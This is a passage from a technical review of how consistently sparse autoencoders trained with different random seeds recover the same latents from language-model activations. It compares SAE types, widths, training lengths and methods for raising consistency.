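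The smallest $k$ is not necessarily the best, because SAEs that activate too few latents may all learn the same mixtures of features. The trend also may not hold everywhere, since Song and colleagues got their highest PW-MCC on Gemma-2-2B at $k = 80$, although they also tried 20 and 40.

### Wider SAEs

The effect of width is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap on Pythia-160M fell as they added latents, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. EleutherAI's earlier post reported that in SAEs with 131,000 latents, more than 30% of the latents differed even under a looser test that checked only whether the encoder and decoder pairings agreed.

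*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 on three models and found that the stable fraction of features did not consistently decline as width increased. It fell at all three Gemma-2 2B layers, for example from 68% to 51% at layer 18, but rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M and hardly changed at layer 7 of GPT-2 (45% to 43%). At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable fraction jumped from 10% to 47% when the width doubled from 32,768 to 65,536. Dead latents could cause such a jump, but the study does not identify the reason.

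These are percentages of a growing total. At layer 7 of GPT-2, about 7,300 of 16,384 latents were stable (45%), compared with about 28,300 of 65,536 (43%). The wider SAEs therefore had almost four times as many latents that nearly every seed found. It is hard to call this divergence, even though the share of latents that fail to return has barely shrunk.

Wider SAEs may also need longer training. With $k = 64$, the average latent fires on one token in 256 in an SAE with 16,384 latents, but on only one in 1,024 in an SAE with 65,536. After the same number of tokens, latents in the wider SAE have therefore had a quarter of the training on average. Liu's results on Pythia-410M support this explanation. With enough training, an apparent limit on the width at which seeds still agreed disappeared, and SAEs that differed almost eightfold in relative width all reached about the same multiple of chance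 agreement.

Short training can't be the whole explanation for disagreement, though. Raising $k$ gives each latent more training on average, and it makes agreement worse.

### Layers and models

In GPT-2, agreement between seeds improved with depth. For SAEs with 16,384 latents, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that 34% of latents were stable and 22% unstable at layer 4, compared with 48% and 3% at layer 10. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early and final layers. SAEs trained on feedforward outputs overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

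So far, there is little evidence that model size itself lowers agreement. The figure for Llama 3 8B is low, but its SAEs had four times as many latents as the main Pythia ones, and Paulo and Belrose trained them on a different text collection. Gemma-2 2B is much larger than GPT-2, yet at a width of 16,384 it had a higher stable fraction at every layer tested, between 56% and 68%.

### Do L1 or TopK SAEs agree more?

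The earliest reports, *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) and *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), gave figures for GPT-2 that Paulo and Belrose summarise as over 90% of latents shared between seeds. Those SAEs had fewer latents than Paulo and Belrose's and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. In Paulo and Belrose's tests on other SAEs, both differences increased agreement between seeds. On GPT-2, they found more overlap for L1 and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even when they controlled for sparsity.

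*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also found that L1 SAEs were the most stable on GPT-2. They explain less variance than TopK SAEs with about the same number of active latents, but this doesn't fully explain their stability, because an L1 SAE was also more stable than a TopK SAE with nearly equal reconstruction. The L1 SAE had an explained variance of 0.856 and a stable fraction of 76%, compared with 0.862 and 62% for the TopK SAE. However, the L1 SAE needed almost three times as many active latents to reach that reconstruction (91, compared with $k = 32$).

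Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK first and L1 last on Pythia-160M. The difference in measures can't fully account for this. Suppose a fraction $s$ of matched pairs have a cosine of at least 0.7. The average cosine is then at least $0.7s$, so an average of 0.474 means that

$$s \le \frac{0.474}{0.7} \approx 0.68.$$

The studies disagree about L1 SAEs, but their TopK results are compatible. In the sparser L1 SAEs on GPT-2, 81% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, so at least 77% must have a counterpart in an average comparison. For TopK SAEs, an average cosine of 0.82 requires only that at least 40% of pairs reach 0.7, which is consistent with 75% doing so. One study uses one-to-one matching and the other nearest neighbours, but that choice makes little difference for TopK SAEs.

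**Dead latents.** A latent that stops firing early in training stays close to its random initial direction and can match a latent in another SAE only by chance. Song and colleagues report more dead latents in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs than in TopK and Gated ones, and the distribution of cosines for their L1 SAEs peaked at zero. If the live L1 latents agreed as well as TopK latents do on average, about half of the L1 latents would have to be dead to produce the L1 average of 0.47, and we don't know whether that many were. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a general training procedure with an extra loss that revives dead latents, which may have prevented the problem. This explanation has the most direct support, but nobody has recomputed Song and colleagues' ranking using only live latents.

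**Penalty strength.** Song and colleagues chose each SAE type's setting by its PW-MCC, without trying to make the types equally sparse, whereas the two studies that favour L1 SAEs compared types at similar sparsity. A stronger penalty might have improved the L1 result on Pythia-160M, since the strongest one tried gave the best result and the GPT-2 L1 SAEs were also more stable when sparser, but it might equally have killed more latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the best L1 penalty was in the middle of the range, and L1 still tied with P-Anneal for last place.

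Song and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0003, for all seven types of SAE. A rate that suits TopK could leave an L1 SAE poorly trained, but none of the three studies reports a test of this.

Width can't explain the conflict, because Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M and the GPT-2 SAEs both had 16,384 latents for 768-dimensional activations. Training length probably can't either. Song and colleagues used 500 million tokens and the GPT-2 study used 1 billion, but this difference could explain the conflict only if L1 SAEs gained more from extra training than TopK SAEs do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* suggests the opposite for BatchTopK, which was far behind L1 after 5 million tokens but had narrowed the gap after 50 million.

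The same study shows that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. It compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Qwen3-8B, 30% of L1 latents and 18% of BatchTopK latents passed the strict rule at 50 million tokens. Lowering the cosine threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 changed the figures to 41% and 49%, putting BatchTopK ahead. The L1 SAEs had more very close matches but also more very poor ones, which would lower an average such as PW-MCC. The choice of measure could therefore explain part of the conflict, but the bound above shows that it can't explain all of it.

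The disagreement over L1 may come from the choice of model. Both studies that favour L1 compared SAE types on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Their JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B, so a type's ranking can change considerably between models, or between the widths used for them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* seems to contradict this explanation, because L1 beat BatchTopK under the strict rule on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, but its SAEs may have shared their initial weights. Two of its three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, such as latent 2782 matched with latent 2782, which would be extremely unlikely with independent seeds. If the weights were shared, latents that died early would keep nearly the same vectors in both SAEs and count as excellent matches, raising the L1 score instead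 of lowering it.

The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled because it accounts for both sparsity and reconstruction. It gives good evidence that L1 SAEs can be more reproducible than TopK SAEs on that model. Song and colleagues' results show that L1 SAEs do not always have this advantage. Comparing live latents under both measures on the same SAEs would show how much of the conflict between the two results remains.

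It is not settled why TopK is less stable on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose suggest that its abrupt cut-off may create more local optima by making the function discontinuous. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* points to the fixed limit on active latents, because applying the limit per batch, as BatchTopK does, gave almost identical results. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, had a stable fraction of 72% with only slightly lower explained variance. A fixed limit may therefore reduce stability less when the same latents also have to work under tighter limits.

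### Reconstruction settles first

All the studies that tracked agreement during training found that it generally improved, but much more slowly than reconstruction. In Liu's small arithmetic transformer, reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when TopK decoders agreed no better than random ones. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

The same delay appears on language models. On Pythia-70M with $k = 64$, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* considered only live latents that matched in both other SAEs or in neither. Of these, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90. In Song and colleagues' runs, PW-MCC rose steadily for all seven SAE types, and BatchTopK was still improving when training ended at 500 million tokens, so their ranking might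 change with longer training.

Some of the disagreement between seeds therefore comes from stopping training too early. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained its main type of SAE on amounts of text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable fraction fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%. The stable fraction was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly.

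More training of the same kind would probably not remove that last 8%. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to local optima, but several equally good solutions could produce the same shares. Their results give a reason to doubt that the cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. Absorption gets worse with longer training, while agreement between seeds improves.

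### Changing the data instead of the seed

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tested how much activation data an SAE needs, both to work well and to learn the same latents as a better-trained one. It compared SAEs trained on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million.

One common test of an SAE replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survives. On Gemma-2-2B, the smallest BatchTopK SAEs came within an average of 0.7 percentage points of the reference on this test, but only 2% of the latents passed the strict rule. The two dictionaries were related, since the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the partner for 67% of latents, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. With 50 million tokens, the difference in prediction shrank to 0.2 points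 and the share of latents passing the strict rule rose to 29%.

Other tests of usefulness, such as whether a single latent can detect a concept, also gave similar results at small and large budgets, and sometimes slightly better ones at small budgets. Two SAEs can therefore perform about equally well without having the same latents. This matters when someone tests an SAE only by its performance and then draws conclusions from individual latents.

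If the SAEs did share initial weights, the 29% reflects only the change in the amount of data, and new seeds would probably have lowered it further. It is also unclear whether the smaller runs had less data or just fewer training steps. According to the study, all runs had the same batch size and number of training steps, and each activation was used only once. These conditions can't all hold, because a run on 5 million tokens would then have fewer steps than a run on 500 million.

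The study also proves that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same dictionary as the data grow. But the proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique. We would expect rising agreement if those assumptions held, but it doesn't establish them, because agreement could still level off below 100%.

Training on a different kind of text is a larger change than training on less of the same text, because it alters how common each feature is. SAEs tend to recover common features first, so two SAEs trained on different collections should divide their latents differently even if they start from identical weights. Song and colleagues note that they did not examine variation from changes in training data or subject area. Most of the agreement rates in the table come from SAEs that saw the same data, often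 in exactly the same order, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* notes that a shared order probably makes latents easier to match. Researchers who train SAEs on the same model but on text they choose themselves should therefore expect less agreement than the table shows.

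## What the latents that fail to reappear are

A latent that doesn't return under a new seed might be noise, with a direction that depends on the random initial weights and reflects little about the network. If so, researchers can ignore it. It might also stand for a real feature that the other run missed, in which case training more SAEs should turn up more such features. Or both runs may cover the same part of activation space with different axes, much as one map might use north and east while another uses northeast and northwest. In that case, individual latents are the wrong thing to compare.

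### How often they fire

Rare latents agree less across seeds. Song and colleagues sorted the matched latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they fire:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine with match | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
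| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Either noise or missed features would produce this trend. A latent that rarely fires gets few updates, so it may stay close to its random starting direction. An SAE with too few latents to cover every feature mostly leaves out rare ones, and the ones it leaves out can differ from run to run.

But rarity explains only a small part of the disagreement. The 127 rarest latents account for about 2% of the total shortfall from perfect similarity, while the 10,013 in the middle group account for 59%. Based on the means and standard deviations, differences between the groups make up only about 6% of the variance in similarity, so two latents that fire equally often can differ greatly in how well they match.

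Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship between how often a latent fired and whether it reappeared. The latents that fired least often had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs, and those that fired most often had one in all eight. Between these extremes, the trend partly reversed, and many latents without a counterpart fired more often than the typical latent that all the SAEs shared.

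*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that on GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. That is 1,800 activations per million tokens, which would fall in the second most active group in the table, and about 1.8 million activations in a billion training tokens. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that these latents fail to reappear, although a few very active latents may be raising the average.

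### What their explanations look like

Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each latent from passages that activate it. They then tested whether a model given only the explanation could identify which other passages activate the latent. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents shared by more SAEs scored higher on average, but some latents without a counterpart also had high scores.

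One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. That latent fired on one or a few characters inside longer words, and its explanation scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to show the contrast, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. They conclude that any one run can miss interpretable features.

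Most poorly matched latents have a somewhat related partner. On the 10-point scale that Song and colleagues used to compare explanations, pairs with cosines below 0.11 averaged only 1.7, and ratings rose steadily with the cosine. Only 345 of the 16,383 pairs had cosines below 0.195, which is not far above the chance level of about 0.15. Another 2,398 were between 0.195 and 0.58. We would expect this partial overlap if two runs divided the same content differently. However, SAEs concentrate on directions in which activations vary most, so even unrelated latents may overlap more than random vectors do, which weakens this evidence.

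Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared explanations that scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Other unstable latents respond to punctuation and formatting. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable using only their explanations.

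This contrast applies mainly to the least reproducible latents. Among those that reappeared in 5% to 10% of the other SAEs, "substring" and "phrase" were equally common, at about 21% each.

Latents for word fragments may be unstable because there are many ways to group the fragments. An SAE without enough latents for every rare fragment has to combine some, and one combination may reduce the loss about as much as another. Some of the unstable latents look like arbitrary combinations, such as one whose explanation lists words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of".

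### Clear explanations on a random network

A latent can have a clear explanation even when the network has learned nothing, so a clear explanation is limited evidence of a learned feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the explanation scores were similar for the trained and random networks, especially for the larger models.

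The scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, so that the vector no longer identified the token. This suggests that token identity is enough to produce good scores. Latents on the random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens. Such a latent is easy to explain, but it shows only that the activations preserve information about the input. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which Heap and colleagues take as a sign of more abstract features.

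Likewise, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, most latents from the randomly initialised GPT-2 did not reappear under new seeds, but their explanations could still score highly. Agreement between seeds therefore showed a difference that might not appear in explanation scores.

The control also weakens the case for calling an unshared latent a missed feature just because it has a clear explanation. The latent for Supreme Court citations tracks a real pattern in the text, but its score doesn't show that the network learned or uses that pattern.

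Some of the low agreement between SAEs trained on a random network could come from missed features rather than noise, since token identities are definite properties of the input that an SAE can find. GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens, but these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. If most latents on the random network detect tokens, as they seem to on Pythia, different runs may cover different tokens.

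### How much they contribute

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested how much unstable latents matter by masking them (setting their activations to zero). For various values of $N$, it masked either $N$ random stable latents or $4N$ random unstable ones, with ten draws of each. It then measured the explained variance of the reconstruction from the remaining latents, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when this reconstruction replaced the original activations.

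At the average rates, $4N$ unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as $N$ stable ones, so their larger number more than compensates for their lower firing rate. Even so, masking the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and raised the next-token loss only modestly, while masking far fewer stable latents worsened both measures much more.

Activation strength probably explains part of the difference, because very strong activations are more common among the stable latents. If a latent's contribution is unrelated to the rest of the reconstruction error, removing it adds the square of its activation to the squared error, so removing a latent that fires half as strongly adds only a quarter as much.

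The experiment can't show that any individual unstable latent is unimportant, because it averages over latents and tokens. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 2. The average loss would rise by only 0.00002, even if the latent were essential where it fires. Song and colleagues warn that consistency measures could lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours. Researchers looking for rare dangerous behaviour could likewise miss it if they discard unstable latents because they have little effect on average.

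Some evidence also suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. In another experiment, the same GPT-2 study started an SAE from latents that had all reappeared fairly often, then trained it briefly. Some of these latents moved towards directions that reappeared less often. We would not expect training to do this if unstable directions were only leftovers from random initial weights.

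### Whether they share a subspace

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* applied its subspace comparison to the unstable latents. Let the columns of $X^{(s)}$ be the decoder vectors of run $s$'s unstable latents, and let $P_r^{(a)}$ be the projection onto the top $r$ singular directions of another run's matrix, $X^{(a)}$, which are the $r$ directions that best capture its columns. The share of run $s$'s unstable latents that these directions capture is

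$$\mathrm{EV}_{a \to s}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_r^{(a)} X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When $a = s$, this is the most that any $r$ directions could capture. Across the 96 SAEs, directions from a different run came close to this maximum.

This can happen even when almost no individual latents match. If two runs each placed 1,600 latents at random in the same 450-dimensional subspace, the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run would typically be below 0.2, far short of the 0.7 threshold.

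However, the subspace is fairly large. The study measures its size by effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to add up to one. Vectors spread equally over 10 perpendicular directions have an effective rank of 10. Unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large groups of stable latents. Chance alone would give subspaces of this size an overlap of 59%, so the agreement at smaller values of $r$ is more informative.

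A second test gives better evidence that unstable latents occupy a distinctive region. The study trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one SAE, then applied it to another. The F1 score was almost the same on both SAEs, at about 0.7 with enough seeds. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2, because unstable latents are a small minority. If unstable latents were pure noise from independent initial weights, a rule learned on one run would not transfer to another.

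The study concludes that seed dependence often reflects a choice of axes within a shared subspace. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* interprets the result the same way. The synthetic test with features in a plane was meant to show that this mechanism can make latents unstable, but the GPT-2 study notes that the test doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

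Missed features could produce the same geometry. Suppose the region contains many real features and each run learns a random subset of them. Two runs would then learn different features but share a subspace, because the features come from the same region. For a latent to reappear in at most 5% of the other runs, each run must learn at most about 5% of these features. The region would therefore need at least 20 times as many features as each run has unstable latents, or roughly 26,000 to 32,000, which is plausible for word fragments.

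At layer 7 of GPT-2, quadrupling the SAE's width lowered the fraction of unstable latents from 8% to 5% but raised their number from about 1,300 to 3,300. Either a long list of rare features or a larger number of arbitrary axes could explain this. A better test would compare the total that each run's unstable latents add to the reconstruction of each input. These totals should agree if the runs differ only in their axes, but not if each run has features that the other lacks. The overlap between decoder vectors can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on when the latents fire.

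Even if the runs differ only in their axes, the choice of axes is not completely free. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that reordering and rescaling are the only exact freedoms within a group of latents that fire together. In a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity constraint, the best solutions all share a subspace but can use different axes within it. In an SAE, rotating the axes generally changes how many latents an input needs or makes some activations negative, which SAEs don't allow. Different axes may therefore give nearly the same loss without being exactly equivalent.

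### Concepts with several dimensions

Some latents may fail to reappear because the concept they represent has no natural set of axes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that a network represents as curved shapes, or manifolds, instead of single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle and years follow a helix. They argue that several sets of latents can represent such a shape equally well, so different seeds can give different but valid results.

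Three latents 120 degrees apart in a plane can represent a circle, since every point on the circle is a combination of the nearest two. If the inputs are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all three latents by 60 degrees gives an equally good solution. But each original latent then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbour in the rotated set, so none of them match.

As with the synthetic features in a plane, this ambiguity matters less when there are more latents. With eight evenly spaced latents in each set, every latent would have a neighbour in the other set with a cosine of at least 0.92. Two-dimensional concepts can therefore explain many unmatched latents only if each concept gets few latents. The two sets can differ more when concepts have more dimensions.

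Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs spread each concept over more latents than it has dimensions. For the concept of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, firing on one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. Across different SAEs, decoder vectors aligned only weakly, and activations on random text aligned slightly better. But on inputs chosen to vary along a single concept, the activations aligned strongly.

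These results support the idea that different latents can represent the same shape, but they don't directly test seed dependence, because the comparison was between SAE architectures rather than seeds. Bhalla and colleagues also note that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the shape in some form, which guarantees part of the agreement. Their examples, such as dates, colours and temperatures, don't resemble the word fragments that are common among GPT-2's unstable latents.

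*PhysSAE* makes a similar claim about function, reporting that the causal localisation of latents is stable even though the dictionaries differ. To measure localisation, it subtracted a latent's contribution from the last hidden layer of a physics-informed network and calculated how small a part of the space-time domain contained 80% of the resulting change in the output. Only 1% to 2% of matched latents had a cosine above 0.7. The average across all matched latents was 0.35, not far above the 0.27 or so that we would expect between nearest neighbours in unrelated dictionaries of this size.

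The evidence for stable localisation is much weaker. It comes from retraining the networks, and the study's written procedure uses only the first of the three SAEs for each network in these tests. The results therefore don't show that SAEs with different seeds would give the same localisation. The reported figures also conflict, since the text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, while the main table lists spreads from 0.11 to 0.33. Control latents with similar average activations, but not chosen for any link to the physical quantity, had effects about as localised. Localisation may therefore be common to most latents in these SAEs, which would make it poor evidence that different runs found the same structure.

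### Identifying subspaces instead of directions

If two runs use different axes for the same subspace, they can still agree on the subspace itself. Suppose the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Changing the axes replaces $V$ with $VR$, where $R$ is a rotation, and

$$(VR)(VR)^\top = V R R^\top V^\top = V V^\top .$$

The matrix $VV^\top$, which projects activations onto the subspace, is therefore the same for both runs. Researchers could use it to measure how active the subspace is on an input, or to remove the subspace's component from the network's activations, without relying on any single latent. Song and colleagues mention this kind of agreement as a possible alternative to matching latents one by one.

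It is hard to tell which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tested ways of grouping them on the top three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Decoder cosines didn't recover the groups, because latents for the same concept can point in very different directions. Measures of which latents fire together worked better. One of these estimates how strongly two latents tend to fire together or apart, given the activity of all the others. Applied to a whole SAE, it recovered known concepts and also found a group that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping unreliable, since many latents respond to a mixture of things.

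A useful subspace must also be small enough to interpret. GPT-2's unstable latents occupy 450 to 500 dimensions, far too many for a person to read as one concept. To replace these latents with something interpretable, researchers would have to divide the subspace into much smaller ones and show that each reappears under new seeds.

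## Training changes that raise consistency

If something specific makes SAEs disagree across seeds, a training change that removes it should make them agree more. Methods for raising consistency therefore also test what causes the disagreement. But agreement can also rise because runs share an initialization or influence each other, and that kind of agreement is weak evidence about the activations.

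### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025, for image models. The method ties the dictionary to the data. It first runs k-means, an algorithm that groups the activations into clusters and returns the centre of each. Every decoder vector must then stay close to a weighted average of these centres. If the rows of $C$ are the centres and the rows of $D$ are the decoder vectors,

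$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert_2 \le \delta .$$

The correction $\Lambda$ lets each vector move up to $\delta$ from its average. Fel and colleagues reported more stable dictionaries and attributed the stability to the constraint.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation, which is that all runs start from the same dictionary. Training starts with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, so $D = C$ initially, and all runs use the same centres $C$. The runs differ only in their encoder weights and the order of the data. The plain SAEs they were compared with started from different random dictionaries.

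Brzozowski and Chung compared pairs of SAEs under four conditions to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. They used DINOv2 activations on pictures of rabbits, as in Fel and colleagues' public example, and activations from the middle layer of Pythia-160M. In the table, distance is one minus the average cosine similarity of decoder vectors after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement.

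| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, started from the k-means centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The archetypal SAE is more stable than a randomly started TopK SAE, as Fel and colleagues found. But a plain TopK SAE that starts from the same centres as the archetypal SAE is more stable still and reconstructs better. The shared start is therefore enough to produce the stability, and the constraint reduces it. The last two rows are the same calculation coded in two ways, because removing the constraint turns an archetypal SAE into a plain TopK SAE that starts at the centres, so neither row confirms the other.

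Brzozowski and Chung also tracked the distance between runs during training, this time using nearest neighbours. With shared centres, the distance between archetypal SAEs was zero throughout. When $W$ and $\Lambda$ started from different random values in each run, the distance began at 0.88, about the same as for two unrelated dictionaries of this size, and fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Plain TopK SAEs with random starts reached about 0.17. The constraint therefore didn't help separate runs find a common dictionary, at least within this amount of training.

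These experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search over training settings. Their results also differ on the same layer of the same model, where archetypal SAEs with a shared start end at a distance of zero in one experiment and 0.170 in the other. The experiments used different text, training lengths and measures, but it isn't clear that these differences explain the whole gap. Despite these limitations, the original claim remains unsupported, because a comparison in which only one method has a shared start can't show that that method's constraint causes agreement.

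Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate problem with the measure. Cosine similarity depends on angles from the origin, so if the activations have a large common mean, all the centres point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine between different centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and subtracting the mean brought both to about zero. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the data, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardising step in the public code. They subtracted the mean in their own tests, so this problem doesn't affect the table.

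*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that archetypal SAEs did not reach competitive reconstruction on text, and *Beyond SAEs* left them out of its comparison for lack of stable results.

### Other shared starts

The same problem can arise without k-means. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it arose in the matches between adjacent layers of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which shared one seed. Latents that start as the same vector in two layers' SAEs and move little during training will still resemble each other afterward.

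*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a shared seed can raise consistency. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M using two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. In their own type of SAE, which gives the latents a fixed order, two runs with the same seed but different text had an average matched cosine of 0.8, and the matched latents had almost the same positions in both SAEs. Agreement was lower with different seeds. The later latents had barely moved from their initial weights, so matches between them come from the shared random initialization and not from Pythia.

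### Coupled runs

Marks and colleagues proposed mutual feature regularisation in 2024. They train several SAEs in parallel and add a penalty that pushes the SAEs to learn similar latents. They reason that latents found in several runs are more likely to reflect something real in the data. With two SAEs, this doubles the training compute.

Training two SAEs together with a penalty for disagreement undermines agreement as a test of identifiability, because the loss rewards it directly. If a subspace has many equally good choices of axes, the two coupled SAEs will tend to settle on the same choice, but another coupled pair could settle on a different one. Agreement within a pair can't show that either SAE has become more accurate. A fair test would train two pairs separately and compare SAEs from different pairs.

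### Pooled dictionaries

Researchers can also combine the features from several runs instead of making the runs agree. Gadgil and colleagues (2025) ensemble independently initialised SAEs, in the simplest case by putting all the SAEs' latents into one large dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* keeps the dictionary at its original size. It collects the decoder vectors of many SAEs trained on GPT-2, discards any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already kept, and estimates how often each remaining vector reappears across the runs. The 16,384 most common vectors initialise the dictionary of a new SAE, which is then trained for about 2 million more tokens.

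The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. A modest number of source SAEs was enough, but ten of them still take ten times as much training as a single SAE. The latents' average explanation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but results were slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information by switching off latents.

The gain in stability comes from selection, so it doesn't explain why the original runs disagreed. The experiment shows that the latents most seeds find are nearly sufficient for reconstruction. An SAE built from the least common latents did worse than one with random initial weights and the same brief training. But selecting common latents doesn't make them more accurate, since selection would also keep an error that every run makes. The method also discards rare features that only a few runs find. A stricter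 test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and compare them.

The same study tested one possible cause more directly. The usual squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little, so training may determine the latents there only loosely. The study therefore replaced the squared length of the error $r = \hat{x} - x$ with

$$r^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r ,$$

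where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the usual loss, and raising it towards 1 gives more weight to the neglected directions. Higher values could reduce the unstable fraction, as this explanation predicts, but they substantially lowered explained variance. The cost is unsurprising, because explained variance still uses the original weighting. Without known features, we can't tell whether the more stable latents were also better ones.

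### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook penalized the size of the weights, which raised agreement on images of digits and had an even larger effect on a language model. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. The penalty raised the fraction of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from under 2% to about 35%, and the average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

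But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. At $k = 40$, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live latents and the penalised one had 1,699. If the percentages above apply at this setting, the number of shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller proportional increase than that in the percentage shared.

The definition of a live latent may account for part of the improvement. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as live if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1. These vectors start out pointing in the same direction, so a latent that never fires could still count as live. The penalty would shrink that latent's encoder vector to zero and remove it from the count. The ordinary SAEs also agreed much less than those in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* on the same model, although that study used a narrower dictionary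 and a looser rule.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary. They expect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. If they are right, the experiment is evidence that spare latents cause disagreement, and the weight penalty is only one way to remove them.

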